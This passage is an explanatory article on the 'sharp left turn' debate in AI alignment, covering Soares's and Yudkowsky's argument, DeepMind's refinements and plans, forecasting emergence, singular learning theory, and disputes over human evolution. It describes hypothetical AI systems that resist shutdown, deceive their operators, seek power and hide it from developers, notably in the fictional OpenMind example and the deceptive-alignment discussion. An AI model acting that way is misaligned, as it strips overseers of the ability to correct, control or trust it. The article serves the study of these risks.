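# The "sharp left turn": the claim that AI capabilities will generalise further than AI alignment

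## What did Nate Soares mean by a "sharp left turn"?

The sharp left turn is a predicted event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system becomes able to do things far outside its training, but the good behaviour its developers trained into it fails to carry over. Nate Soares, an American AI safety researcher, named the idea in June 2022. Researchers have argued over it since, and the *Sharp Left Turn* entry on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for people in the field, lists a dozen posts that defend, refine or attack it.

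A system's capabilities are its abilities to predict, plan and bring about results. Its alignment is the degree to which it pursues what its developers intend. Capabilities or alignment generalise if they keep working in situations unlike those in training. Researchers call the change from training situations to later ones a distribution shift. The sharp left turn would be a very large distribution shift in which the system's capabilities would generalise but its alignment would not.

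The term comes from *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), a short essay by Nate Soares. He became executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on existential risk from AI, in June 2015 and is now its president. The essay appeared on the forum LessWrong on 15 June, according to GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading the forum, and MIRI's blog republished it on 4 July. Soares cut it out of a longer piece with help from Rob Bensinger, and says at the top that he isn't terribly happy with it. He also says that he is summarising his view instead of arguing for it, and several of the steps rest on analogy alone.

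### Why reality corrects beliefs and not goals

MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had published the core of the argument ten days earlier, on 5 June, in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will kill everyone. AGI here means a system with the kind of broad ability that humans have and chimpanzees lack. Steven Byrnes's overview of the debate, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), treats Soares's essay as an elaboration of Yudkowsky's.

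The most important passage is about what training can correct. Suppose a network is trained to predict the next frame of a video and has picked up a false belief about how objects fall. The belief increases its prediction error. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its error, so it changes whatever produced the mistake. The correction also tends to fit with everything else the network has learned, because all of it describes the same world. Yudkowsky describes this by saying that reality "hits back" at a wrong belief.

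Goals get no such treatment. Take two imaginary systems, one that wants to help its operators and one that wants its operators to give it high ratings. If helpfulness earns high ratings in every training case, the two behave identically and have the same error, and nothing in the training signal favours the first. They part ways only in a case that training never covered, such as a chance to deceive the operators or take control of the ratings. Yudkowsky's general point is that a great many goals are coherent, and that many of them fit any given set of training cases. (Training might still favour one goal for some other reason, for instance because it is simpler for a network to represent. The argument needs that bias not to point reliably at the goal the developers had in mind.)

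Yudkowsky also argues that a relatively simple core explains why complicated thinking machines work at all, and that this is why general intelligence exists rather than just a collection of unrelated tricks. He sees no comparable simple core of alignment for training to find. He therefore concludes that once capabilities start to generalise far, they generalise further than alignment.

### The attractor well and its free parameter

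From this, Soares forecast that a team will at some point get an AI that generalises well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, to the point where it threatens the world more or less single-handedly. It probably won't need specific training for its most impressive feats. At the same time, its alignment will turn out to have been shallow. A team at DeepMind later divided this forecast into separate claims, but Soares presents it as one story with one mechanism.

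Soares calls the mechanism an attractor well. Marbles that roll into a bowl from different sides end up at the same low point. Similarly, many different kinds of training teach an AI the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, because the same logical structure underlies them all. Soares compares this to arithmetic. People can pool and share out apples in endless ways, but the same few laws govern every case, so a system that has learned those laws can handle cases it has never seen.

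But the well leaves the system's goal open, as a free parameter. Skill at planning is equally useful for curing a disease and for spreading one. Soares sees no comparably strong force pulling the goal towards human preferences.

Soares makes the stronger claim that sliding into the well is liable to break the alignment a system already has, so the system might not keep the goals and habits its training gave it, even if those were tolerable. His reason is that almost any goal gives a capable system an incentive to keep running and to keep its options open. As Yudkowsky puts it, you can't bring the coffee if you're dead. An AI that accepts shutdown because its developers trained it to is therefore making an exception to its general way of reasoning, and Soares expects the general reasoning to override the exception. Yudkowsky compares this training to taking a system that has worked out arithmetic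 and teaching it that, as a special case, 222 + 222 = 555. The training may hold on the problems it covered but will probably fail on new ones.

An AI is corrigible if it is willing to let its operators correct, limit or shut it down. Yudkowsky reports that MIRI tried and failed to write down a coherent formula for an agent that would let itself be shut down without actively seeking shutdown. This is some evidence that corrigibility fits badly with goal-directed reasoning, but it is weaker evidence about neural networks, because nobody builds them from such formulas.

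A commenter on Soares's essay points out that it gives no reason to expect an AI to learn to solve scientific problems and to pursue goals coherently, including by avoiding shutdown, at about the same time. Each ability may well have a common structure, but Soares treats the two structures as one without arguing that they are. The commenter draws a comparison with physics. Matter and energy are fundamentally the same thing, yet humanity learned to use enormous amounts of energy without becoming able to make matter in bulk, because even a little matter takes a huge amount of energy to make. If scientific skill comes much earlier than coherent goal pursuit, developers could get a great deal of useful research out of AI systems before the incentive to resist shutdown mattered.

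### What Soares takes from human evolution

Soares relies on a single historical case, human evolution. Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, which is how well an organism's genes spread through its own offspring and those of its relatives. An optimiser is a process that searches for good solutions. Alignment researchers call evolution an outer optimiser and the human brain, which evolution produced, an inner optimiser. In AI, the training algorithm is the outer optimiser, and a search for solutions inside the trained system would be the inner one.

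He draws two lessons from the case, one of which is about speed. Human abilities rose abruptly by the standards of evolution, and humans with machines far outdo every other animal in, for example, airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. Nobody had to breed generations of rocket engineers, killing off the worst, before people could land on the Moon. Soares uses this against those who expect that some larger body, such as a state, will already have a slightly weaker AI that keeps any one system from taking control of the future. He lists their usual replies but declines to answer them: natural selection is an unintelligent process, humans may not have been so far above the trend, and the real cause may have been culture, which can't be invented twice.

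The other lesson is that greater intelligence improved humans' beliefs but left their goals unchanged. Apes eat because they are hungry and have sex because it feels good, and in their environment both habits serve genetic fitness. They can't do these things for the sake of fitness, because they have no way to think about it. Humans can think about it, but they still don't eat or have sex for that reason. They invented condoms, and they'd resist anyone who tried to replace their enjoyment of food with a fitness calculation. Soares adds in a footnote that clever people are often eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but not to replace their appetites with explicit pursuit of fitness.

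According to Yudkowsky, humans diverged from what natural selection favoured only late in their rise. On his rough dating, that rise took 50,000 years, and humans had still not diverged when farming arrived about 40,000 years in. Contraception came later, in a burst of technology far too quick for evolution to respond to. If AI followed the same course, good behaviour through most of its rise would be weak evidence of how it would behave at the end.

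Neither lesson depends on the other. A species could gain its powers suddenly and keep its old aims, or gain them gradually and drift away from those aims. The sharp left turn requires both lessons to hold for AI, and critics have disputed each.

### The OpenMind example

Soares imagines how the turn would look from inside a fictional company called OpenMind. Its engineers train AI systems in video games and simulated worlds, and find it easy to make them pursue an objective described in plain English. The engineers train the systems to let certain characters remove them from a game, as practice for accepting shutdown, and not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, as practice for limiting their impact on their surroundings. The systems also train on moral dilemmas, and learn to give the right answers as readily as they learn anything else. The engineers conclude that alignment turned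 out to be easy.

Then one of the systems goes through the sharp left turn. OpenMind had also trained it not to persuade itself that bad situations are unlikely, and this training generalises without trouble. But the system no longer accepts shutdown, and it starts trying to avoid being switched off and to deceive its operators where that helps. It also stops limiting its impact, and the engineers can no longer direct it towards an objective they choose.

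A habit persists if it makes the system more effective at pursuing its goals, whatever they are. Facing unpleasant facts helps with this, but accepting shutdown almost never does. Soares doesn't say what happens to the moral training. By the same reasoning, the system would keep its knowledge of which replies people consider correct, because that knowledge is useful, but would lose any tendency to act on it.

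Soares thinks two further problems come right after this one: directing a capable AI towards a chosen objective, and making it corrigible. Yudkowsky's strawberry problem, which combines them, is to get an AI to put two strawberries, identical at the cellular level, on a plate and then do nothing else. The AI would need to be very capable to copy the cells. Its developers would have to be able to direct it for it to make strawberries and not something else, and it would have to be corrigible, or something close to it, to stop afterwards.

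### Misreadings, and whether anything could refute the claim

Soares says in a footnote that recursive self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself to be smarter and then uses the gain to redesign itself again, is one way a sharp left turn could happen, but that he means something broader. Many people think of recursive self-improvement when they hear the term. Humans became far more capable than other animals without it, since they neither understand nor control their own minds well enough to rebuild them. The turn also differs from a fast takeoff, which is a very rapid rise in AI capabilities whether or not alignment fails with it.

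Soares also denies that a model's good scores on moral questions are evidence against his claim. He argues that such a model has learned what people approve of, which is a capability. He notes that chimpanzees pick up human cues more easily than squirrels do. But he says it doesn't follow that a chimpanzee with an enhanced mind would be more likely than an enhanced squirrel to give up its hunger and eat purely for the sake of genetic fitness. He expects AI systems to improve on various measures of alignment before the turn, making people feel safer than they are.

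Soares himself raises the objection that his claim is unfalsifiable if evidence that alignment is easy never counts against it. He replies that he is naming in advance some observations that he would not treat as evidence against him, partly so that he can point back to the list when people later ask him to change his mind. He concedes that his view is awkward in one respect, because most of the advance warning he expects the world to get had already arrived by 2022, so people who were unconvinced then are likely to stay unconvinced until it is too late.

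A developer would see good test scores if Soares is wrong, but also if he is right and the turn hasn't happened yet, so the scores do little to show which is the case. They can't support his claim either, so his confidence has to rest on the abstract argument and the example of evolution.

He does name two kinds of evidence that could change his mind: a technical understanding of intelligence that undermined his picture of how it works, and AI passing certain thresholds of capability without a sharp left turn. He admits that he can't specify these thresholds and only hopes to recognise them when he sees them. A full superintelligence that never took the turn would also convince him, but too late to be of use. AI systems have become far more capable since 2022, but because Soares committed himself to no particular threshold, neither he nor a critic can show that they have passed one that counts.

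### The complaint about research plans

Soares compares solving alignment to mastering any other scientific field, and says the idea that he considers it extraordinarily hard is one of his least favourite misconceptions about his views. His pessimism came from looking at what researchers were working on. Four weeks after the essay, *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022) went through the field's proposals one at a time, mostly as dialogues between Soares and imaginary versions of the people behind them. He warned that he had probably misunderstood some of them, and he had checked only a few of the dialogues with the people concerned.

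He tests each plan in much the same way, by asking what would keep the property it relies on in place through the turn. Owen Cotton-Barratt hoped to train AI systems to be truthful and then ask them whether they were plotting anything. Soares answers that nobody knows how to keep a highly capable system aimed even at making as much diamond as possible, though diamond is only carbon atoms in a regular lattice. Truthfulness is much harder to define, since it involves what the operators believe and what counts as misleading them. Eric Drexler proposed dividing AI into narrow services, none of which pursues goals of its own. Soares expects the services either to be too weak to matter or to contain an AGI, which would leave the whole alignment problem unsolved.

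Another plan would train a second system to report what the main one knows, so that developers could catch the first signs of deception and train them away. Soares objects that the main system might develop new concepts that the second couldn't interpret. In his analogy, someone scans the brains of mammals throughout their evolution and learns to read them rather well, until one species invents language and abstract mathematics. The old methods would then fail just when they were most needed.

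Soares thinks John Wentworth's research on natural abstractions, the idea that the world determines which concepts are useful to any mind, addresses the central problem, though he doubts it will succeed. He endorses interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, but considers most of it not ambitious enough. He also approves of work by Scott Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy, two researchers supported by MIRI. The rest of the field seems to him to spend most of its hours on other problems, and he sums up his forecast as "death by problem not assailed".

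In several of his replies, Soares accuses a plan of assuming the hard problem away. His exchange with an imaginary Vivek Hebbar shows that this accusation depends on where an AI's gains in ability come from. The imaginary Hebbar points out that if developers can judge outcomes well, every training step teaches an AI something about both what to aim for and how to get it, so enough training should produce a system that is both capable and aligned. Soares answers that this holds only if the gains in ability come from training. He expects many of them to come from elsewhere, much as modern human abilities sit largely in culture and textbooks rather than in the genome, and he thinks those gains would bring no alignment with them. A researcher who expects training to keep supplying most of the gains will judge the same plans more favourably, because developers would then get a chance to correct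 a system at every step that makes it more capable.

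## What would have to be true for a sharp left turn to happen?

In August 2022 Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma, Ramana Kumar and Mary Phuong, safety researchers at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, broke Soares's story into claims that people could dispute one at a time. Their post, *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model*, has three:

1. Capabilities generalise far. An AI system does impressive things in many domains that its developers never trained it for, without extra tuning for each.
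2. Alignment techniques that worked on earlier systems fail during this transition.
3. Humans can't intervene, because they don't notice in time or because they notice and can't fix the problem fast enough.

They add two optional sub-claims to the first claim, and either would raise the risk. Claim 1a is that abilities in different domains all generalise at the same time. Claim 1b is that they do so in a phase transition, an abrupt change in what a system has learned.

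Claim 1 is necessary because nobody is going to train an AI to disempower humanity, so a system that becomes good at it must have learned the ability from training on something else. Without claim 1, an AI is dangerous only at the things its developers taught it, and they can test for those. How strong the claim is depends on what counts as a new domain. One commenter pointed out that people who learn to crawl on hardwood can crawl on carpet, but people who learn to hunt fly larvae need more training before they can hunt big game.

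Without claim 2, AI becomes far more capable and stays aligned, which is a fast takeoff at worst. Without claim 3, alignment fails but someone notices and fixes it. A sharp left turn could still happen without either sub-claim. If abilities arrive at different times, a system that is still bad at deception might help developers with alignment research. If they arrive gradually, people are more likely to notice, though they could still fail to find a fix.

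The arguments for the claims come mostly from Yudkowsky's list, and the support for claim 3 looks thin. The team cites his view that the world can't coordinate to avoid building AGI. Even if he's right, the people who build it might still notice the warning signs and be able to act on them.

### Where the extra capability could come from

Developers shape an AI mainly through gradient descent, so the team looks for ways a system could improve outside it, as human culture builds up outside the genome. An AI might write documents to itself and build on them, or search for prompts that make it work better. It might also run a search inside its own network, reason about how to think better, or hand work to subordinate AIs, three possibilities the team takes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Or training might produce a general method of learning that replaces many domain-specific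 rules and picks up new skills much faster than gradient descent did.

Memory is probably the easiest case to picture. Suppose developers give a model a store of notes that lasts from one task to the next. Its knowledge grows while its parameters stay the same, until it knows enough to behave quite differently from the system they tested. Withholding the memory may not prevent this. If people act on the model's outputs, the consequences appear in its later inputs, so it can leave notes to itself in the outside world. A model could also get faster at thinking. The team imagines an input, such as an explanation of how to reason step by step in some field, that lets the model do a week's worth of thinking with the computing power it previously needed for a day's worth.

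For the abrupt version, claim 1b, they propose a capability overhang. The system improves steadily at many skills, but one missing skill holds back its performance in many domains. When it gains that skill, all the others become useful at once. Their main candidate for the missing skill is situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and of how people train, test and use it. A model that has it can include itself in its plans. A few worked examples in a prompt can similarly bring out an ability that a language model already had. In such a case, no gradient update happens during the jump, so an alignment technique that works through gradient updates cannot operate then.

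These mechanisms plausibly explain how capabilities could outgrow training. They don't yet give a reason for alignment to fail, since a model with good goals would presumably write itself notes that served those goals. The team left claim 2 for a second post.

In November 2022, DeepMind's safety researchers acknowledged in *Threat Model Literature Review* that the evidence for abruptness was also weak. They saw gradient descent producing capabilities gradually, without jumps. The best apparent counterexample is grokking, in which a small network fits its training examples early but starts to get new examples right only much later, and rather suddenly. Even there, they thought, the circuits that generalise arguably grow gradually through training. They added that Soares's view doesn't predict jumps in the systems of the time, so the absence of jumps is little evidence against it.

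### Whether anyone would see it coming

Claim 3 is much weaker if developers get a warning. In a 2022 post, *We may be able to see sharp left turns coming*, alignment researchers Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda argued that developers might. They looked at published results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. On seven tasks, accuracy rose sharply once models reached a certain size, but the log-likelihood of the correct answer (the logarithm of the probability a model gives it) rose smoothly. Accuracy can stay flat while that probability rises from 1% to 20%, if the model always gives some wrong answer a higher probability.

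Perez and Nanda suggested tracking power-seeking and situational awareness in the same way, before models act on either, and testing countermeasures early. They later clarified that they hoped to predict whether such behaviour would appear, not when.

Commenters disagreed about how much the smooth curves prove. One defended the idea by pointing out that accuracy on a task with several steps can jump even when accuracy on each step improves smoothly. If a task takes ten correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 50% of the time almost never finishes it, one at 90% finishes about a third of the time, and one at 99% finishes about 90% of the time. Another objected that Perez and Nanda had shown smooth curves only for tasks where accuracy jumped. If the curves look just as smooth for tasks where accuracy stays flat, they can't be used to predict which abilities are about to appear.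 This objection seems right, and Perez and Nanda's post has no data to answer it.

A rising probability of some alarming behaviour might also mean only that the model is becoming more coherent in general. In one set of results that a commenter cited, the probabilities of right and wrong answers rose together as models grew, and diverged only at a little over 10²² computing operations. It's also hard to know what to measure. A biologist who tested chimpanzees for the ability to invent algebra would have found no sign of it, although their close relatives, humans, did invent it.

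Later work made some progress on predicting when new abilities will appear. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) describes giving today's weaker models extra training on a task, such as the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. The ability then appears in smaller models than it would without the extra training, and how much smaller depends on the amount of extra data. Researchers can use that pattern to estimate when a future model will show the ability without extra training. Researchers still disagreed about whether the jumps in ability are real or an effect of how tests are scored when *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) reviewed the question.

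All of this concerns whether capabilities jump and whether people notice. One of Perez and Nanda's readers complained that rapid generalisation of capabilities isn't the same thing as a sharp left turn. Developers could forecast that a model will soon be able to deceive them and still not know whether it will try to.

### Relying on the model to keep its own goals

Krakovna, Varma and Kumar wrote their second post with Rohin Shah, also of DeepMind. The post describes the plan they considered most promising for getting through a sharp left turn, and the ways it could fail. The plan is to find a model with good goals before the transition and rely on it to preserve those goals. If that works, it matters less that techniques such as interpretability may stop working partway through.

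The model needs beneficial goals and situational awareness, and it must acquire them in that order. A model that understands its training while it still has bad goals has a reason to behave well until training is over, which researchers call deceptive alignment. So the developers would monitor a model as it trains and follow a decision tree:

- If it has situational awareness but isn't yet pursuing goals, start the search again.
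- If it has undesirable goals, or shows early signs of deceptive alignment, start again.
- If a jump in capabilities is coming and the model doesn't have good goals, start again.
- If it has good goals but no situational awareness, train it to have situational awareness.

Every branch assumes that developers can read a model's goals and self-knowledge. The team hopes to do this with interpretability and with methods for getting a model to report what it really believes, but it admits that interpretability still works at too low a level to identify a complex goal. The team also worries that deceptively aligned models far outnumber models with good goals, and that training may favour them. Forecasting a jump doesn't establish whether the current model is aligned, so developers who restart after every warning could discard an aligned model. They might also find the procedure too expensive to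 follow.

One commenter doubted that an AI could have the goal of human flourishing before it had situational awareness. The AI would need to understand what humans and flourishing are, and the commenter thought it couldn't understand either without that awareness. At best it would have some stand-in for the goal, and the outcome would depend on how the stand-in changed later.

The rest of the plan depends on the model. A system with almost any goal has a reason to ensure its future versions share that goal, since otherwise they won't pursue it. Soares fears this kind of reasoning because it leads an AI to resist shutdown. The DeepMind team wants to use the same reasoning, which would protect a good goal just as well as a bad one.

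The model also has to be able to keep its goals, which means foreseeing how a new way of thinking might change them. Claim 1a matters here because if the ability to reflect on goals arrives only with all the other abilities, it arrives too late. The team thinks reflection probably comes earlier, because predicting a change in your goals is easier than achieving them. Many people who are bad at planning can still tell that a trip to Las Vegas might turn them into gamblers. A model that foresaw such a change could decline to go through the transition. The team quotes Christiano's hope that an aligned model would treat the risks of new ways of thinking as its own problem to solve, with humans helping it much as they'd help a future generation.

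Human history is somewhat encouraging, because human values seem to have survived the invention of language and writing. But the team points out that those values may have lasted only because natural selection kept favouring things like relationships and social status, not because anybody deliberately preserved them.

How precisely an AI's goals must be preserved depends on what kind of agent the transition produces. If it produces an expected utility maximiser, an agent that always picks the action with the best average result on one fixed scale, a small error in that scale could be disastrous. Humans became better planners without becoming that consistent, and the team finds it plausible that the same would be true of an AI. A model could still fail to notice a subtle change in its goals, or understand what people want too crudely to preserve the right goals.

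The most serious objection came from a commenter who thought the plan guarded against the wrong failure. In a sharp left turn, a system can keep its original goals and still stop doing what people want. It did what they wanted earlier only because it was too weak to find a better way to achieve those goals.

Krakovna replied that she counts generalising a goal correctly as part of preserving it, and agreed that this is a significant challenge for the plan. She expected that a model sufficiently aligned to the goal of being helpful would ask for feedback when its concepts changed and it was no longer clear how the goal applied. But this helps only if the model learned to be helpful and not, as in Yudkowsky's example, to get high ratings. In a further reply, the team granted that the plan sets this problem aside by assuming a model with good goals, and that a lot depends on that assumption.

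Another reader concluded that, on this plan, the sharp left turn hardly affects what anyone should do, since humans must finish most of the alignment work well before it starts. In other words, the plan mostly moves the difficulty back to the search for a good model rather than refuting claim 2.

### A special case of a broader worry

When Krakovna later looked back at the first post, she still endorsed the three claims but had come to see the sharp left turn as a special case of the threat model in *Clarifying AI X-risk*. Members of DeepMind's safety team published that threat model in November 2022 as the path to catastrophe from misaligned AI that they considered most likely. In this scenario, developers scale up deep learning and train the resulting model on human feedback. Some of that feedback rewards the wrong behaviour, and some of what the model learns carries over to new situations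 as the wrong goal. The model learns to plan and seek power, and hides this from its developers. Society doesn't respond adequately to the warnings.

According to Krakovna, that story requires capabilities to generalise far and humans to fail to intervene, but the capabilities don't have to arrive together or suddenly. It requires only a weak version of claim 2, in which existing techniques happen to miss the deception. She doubts the strong version, that the techniques are fundamentally unfit for more capable systems.

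If she's right, showing that AI capabilities grow smoothly would rule out the sharp left turn but leave a broader route to disaster open. An AI that deceives its developers is evidence for that broader route, but it supports the sharp left turn only if the deception came with a large gain in capability that defeated methods which had worked until then.

### The other meaning of SLT

The second DeepMind post and Krakovna's later review of the first abbreviate the sharp left turn to SLT, although the first post always spells it out. In alignment research, SLT now usually means singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's mathematical theory of learning, which is unrelated to Soares's argument.

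The theory starts from the fact that many settings of a neural network's parameters compute the same function. The best settings therefore form a curve or surface. Classical statistics instead assumes a single best point and penalises a model for every parameter. Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI safety* that Watanabe replaced this penalty with one based on the learning coefficient, λ. A small λ means that many settings are nearly as good as the best ones, and researchers use λ to measure how simple a solution is.

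The main result concerns a Bayesian learner, which weighs all parameter settings by how well they predict the data. It favours whichever solution has the lower free energy, approximately

free energy = nL + λ log n

where n is the number of data points, L is the solution's average loss (its error) and log is the natural logarithm. The loss term grows much faster than the complexity term, so simple solutions win when data are scarce and accurate ones win later.

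For example, solution A might have L = 0.10 and λ = 5, while solution B, which is more accurate but more complex, has L = 0.09 and λ = 50. At 10,000 data points, A has a free energy of about 1,046 and B about 1,361, so the learner favours A. At 100,000, A has about 10,058 and B about 9,576, so it favours B. The two free energies are equal at about 48,600 data points. Only 1,000 data points later, the odds under the formula are already more than 8,000 to 1 for B, which is why researchers describe the switch as a phase transition.

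The approximation leaves out smaller terms, and *Programs as Singularities* (2025) warns that these can matter. Watanabe proved the full formula for Bayesian learners, but Levine calls it a central open question whether the same geometry predicts what gradient descent finds. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that the theory is of limited use for real networks, partly because they are finite and have so many dimensions.

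The sharp left turn and singular learning theory get mixed up because people in both subjects talk about phase transitions and about how networks behave outside training. The two are also related. Yudkowsky's argument depends on different goals fitting the training data equally well, and singular learning theory describes which of several equally accurate solutions a Bayesian learner favours, namely the one with the smallest λ. But this doesn't imply a sharp left turn without further assumptions. The formula contains no term for what developers intend, so solution B could be better or worse aligned than A.

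"SLT" now refers much more often to singular learning theory than to the sharp left turn. LessWrong's *Singular Learning Theory* page, last edited in August 2026, lists dozens of posts, many of which use "SLT" in this sense in their titles. The AI Alignment Forum's page on the sharp left turn was last edited in December 2024. Recent research papers such as *Patterning* (2026) also define SLT as singular learning theory. The title of one 2023 LessWrong question mentions both subjects, using "SLT" for the theory and writing out "sharp left turn".

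Grammar often shows which meaning of "SLT" is intended. A sharp left turn is an event, so people write "an SLT" or "before the SLT", but they use no article for singular learning theory. Nearby mentions of Watanabe, Bayesian statistics, free energy or learning coefficients also point to the theory, while mentions of Soares, threat models or takeoff point to the sharp left turn.

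## Does human evolution give evidence for a sharp left turn?

Soares took two lessons from human evolution: human abilities rose abruptly, and human goals didn't follow what natural selection had favoured. Critics have made different arguments against each lesson.

### Why human abilities took off

The best-known criticism of the first lesson is *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (April 2023) by the alignment researcher Quintin Pope, which later won first prize in an essay contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Pope accepts that human abilities grew rapidly, but argues that they did so for a reason specific to evolution, which doesn't apply to AI training.

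An animal learns a great deal during its life, but that learning is lost when it dies. Its offspring inherit genes that natural selection has changed very slightly, and they start learning from scratch. Through culture, humans passed some of what they had learned to their children, who could build on it, so learning began to accumulate. Brains learn far faster than genes change, so progress sped up enormously.

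Pope puts rough numbers on this. Suppose a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years:

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.2 billion updates

Genes update once per generation. If only 1 part in 10,000 of what a generation learns enters the culture, culture still advances about 100,000 times faster than genes.

The estimate treats one update to a brain as worth about as much as one generation of natural selection. Pope thinks the brain's update is probably worth more, but both this and the 1 in 10,000 figure are guesses. Much of what people learn is also redundant, since every child learns to walk, for example. Culture would still be much faster even with large errors in the estimate. If only 1 part in 10 million survived, it would be more than 100 times faster. The argument depends more on an assumption outside the arithmetic, that almost no learning passed from one generation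 to the next before human culture.

AI developers don't throw learning away like this. They put most of their computing power into a single large run, rather than training millions of small models for billions of steps each, deleting them all and then making one small change to the design. They usually train each new model from scratch, but with far more computing power than the last one. If each model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used only about a ninth as much as the newest, so recovering everything that went into them would help only a little.

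For AI training to repeat the human case by the same mechanism, Pope thinks a developer would have to do three things:

1. Deliberately build an obvious inner optimiser whose own training objective makes no mention of human values.
2. Give it billions of times more optimisation power than the outer optimiser.
3. Let it run with no supervision, limits or intervention from the outer optimiser.

The human brain meets all three conditions, except that nobody created it deliberately. It learns from pleasure, pain and failed predictions, none of which is defined in terms of genetic fitness, and natural selection doesn't intervene when someone learns the wrong thing. Pope considers the second condition absurd for AI, even on purely commercial grounds. One experimental method, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, used 10 to 40 times more computing power on its inner loop than on its outer one, and later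 researchers got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner loop.

One reader wondered whether long chains of thought, the text a model writes while working through a hard problem, now nearly meet the conditions. Another answered that developers can train a model on the content of its reasoning, whereas natural selection has no access to what an animal saw or thought. A model also starts each new chain of thought with what it learned in earlier training. An AI that kept learning for months with nobody checking it would meet the conditions better.

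Pope compares evolution to a fictional carmaker, EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes explode. Other carmakers investigate and discover that insane space clowns run the company and have used landmines as hubcaps. The other carmakers therefore don't need to worry that cars in general tend to explode. They may still have to stop fuel tanks from catching fire, but studying EVO-Inc. won't help them do it.

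### How much one case can prove

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied that human evolution does give some evidence about AI. If civilisation had developed slowly and steadily over millions of years, and people had consciously tried to spread their genes, everyone would find that reassuring about AI. The opposite happened, so he argued that we should be at least somewhat worried.

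Pope replied that Soares's argument works only if some general property of optimisation processes caused the human takeoff and will also cause a sharp left turn in AI. The takeoff is evidence for such a property only if it would have been unlikely without one. Pope thinks it was almost certain either way, because any species whose brains learn so much faster than its genes will take off once it can pass its learning on. He regards Mowshowitz's imaginary world as close to impossible.

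Suppose, for illustration, that someone starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a general cause exists, and that the human takeoff was certain if it does.

| Chance of the human takeoff without a general cause | Chance of a general cause, given the takeoff |
|---|---|
| 1% | 96% |
| 10% | 71% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 22% |
| 100% | 20% |

On Pope's view, the reader ends up in the last row, back at 20%. His argument removes a reason to believe in the sharp left turn but gives no reason to disbelieve it, so anyone who found Soares's abstract argument convincing can remain convinced.

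Mowshowitz conceded that if the human takeoff was bound to happen, people should stop citing it and discuss the mechanisms directly. But he thought most people wouldn't find those mechanisms obvious before seeing the result.

He also complained that Pope's standard would rule out most arguments from past cases, since some difference in causes can always be found. Pope replied that most facts are indeed no evidence about each other, just as the dust on his pillow is no evidence about North Korea's nuclear programme. Evolution and AI training do have some causes in common, but these have different effects in each. For example, in both, a stronger optimiser that runs for longer makes more progress. This implies that current trends in AI will continue, but that a species that has just begun to pass on what it learns will suddenly progress much faster.

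On Pope's three conditions, Mowshowitz thought the inner optimiser did not need to be deliberate or billions of times more powerful, only better at the things that matter. Pope replied that he had listed what it would take to repeat the human case by the same mechanism, and that AI could become misaligned in other ways. This seems fair, but it limits what he has shown. Mowshowitz also argued that AI systems doing AI research would resemble humans teaching humans, and could speed up progress just as dramatically. Pope granted some resemblance, but pointed out that this would be a fast takeoff, not in itself a sharp left turn.

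### Whether anyone knows what culture did

Pope's conclusion depends on his explanation of why human capabilities grew so quickly. Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, doubts that explanation. Kulveit's *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* (2023) points out that animals had many ways to pass things on besides genes. For example, young animals imitate their parents and inherit useful microbes, and beavers inherit dams.

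Kulveit relies most on mirror neurons, which fire both when an animal performs an action and when it watches another animal perform it. About 10% of the neurons in certain regions of the monkey cortex do this. Kulveit takes them as a sign that monkeys could learn a lot by copying, although their presence doesn't establish how much monkeys actually learn that way. If monkeys could already learn by copying, and passing on more knowledge would have been so valuable, it's odd that they hadn't done more of it.

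Perhaps animals already passed on as much information as was worth passing on, until something made it worth passing on more. Kulveit suggests this was culture itself, a second evolutionary process in which ideas compete and spread between brains. Through this process, humans discovered fire, symbolic language and trade. To show how this differs from Pope's account, Kulveit imagines a world where anyone who repeats a certain string of 128 bits can cast a spell that raises their fitness by 50%. Our ancestors could easily have been able to pass on 128 bits long before anyone happened to find the right ones. A history like this is much more prone to sudden jumps than the one Pope describes.

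Modern humans are poor evidence for which story is true, because thousands of generations have adapted to living with culture since it began. Similarly, Chihuahuas are much more docile than wolves, but that doesn't show that dog breeding began because wolves had an untapped supply of docility.

In the comments, Jacob Cannell, who also writes about AI on LessWrong, defended something close to Pope's account. He argued that none of the animal channels can carry much general knowledge about the world without symbolic language, and that civilisation needs enough new knowledge to outlive the people who discovered it. Kulveit replied that symbolic language is the kind of invention that could arrive suddenly. Another commenter questioned how abrupt the takeoff was. *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago and had no dramatic technological lead at first. Farming began only about 12,000 years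 ago and arose independently in six places, which is hard to explain by a single lucky invention.

Kulveit doesn't think evolution supports strong conclusions about jumps in AI either. But not knowing the cause of the human takeoff doesn't put the reader in the last row of the table. If a reader gives even odds to Pope's account and to one on which the takeoff had only a 10% chance of happening without a general cause, they should put the overall chance of it happening without one at 55%. The invented prior of 20% then rises to 31%, so the human case looks like weak evidence for abruptness.

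### Whether humans kept the values evolution gave them

The dispute over the second lesson is partly about what Soares was claiming. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (October 2022), Soares separated a weak claim from a strong one. The weak claim is that humans don't literally try to maximise their inclusive genetic fitness, and regularly trade it off against other things. The strong claim is that if an AI cared about what is good only in the way that humans care about genetic fitness, the future would not be very good.

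He defends the weak claim with a more extreme version of his example about replacing people's enjoyment of food. In this version, somebody offers to kill you and use your atoms to build something that spreads your genes as effectively as those atoms can. A true fitness maximiser would eagerly accept, but hardly any human would, so the weak claim seems clearly right.

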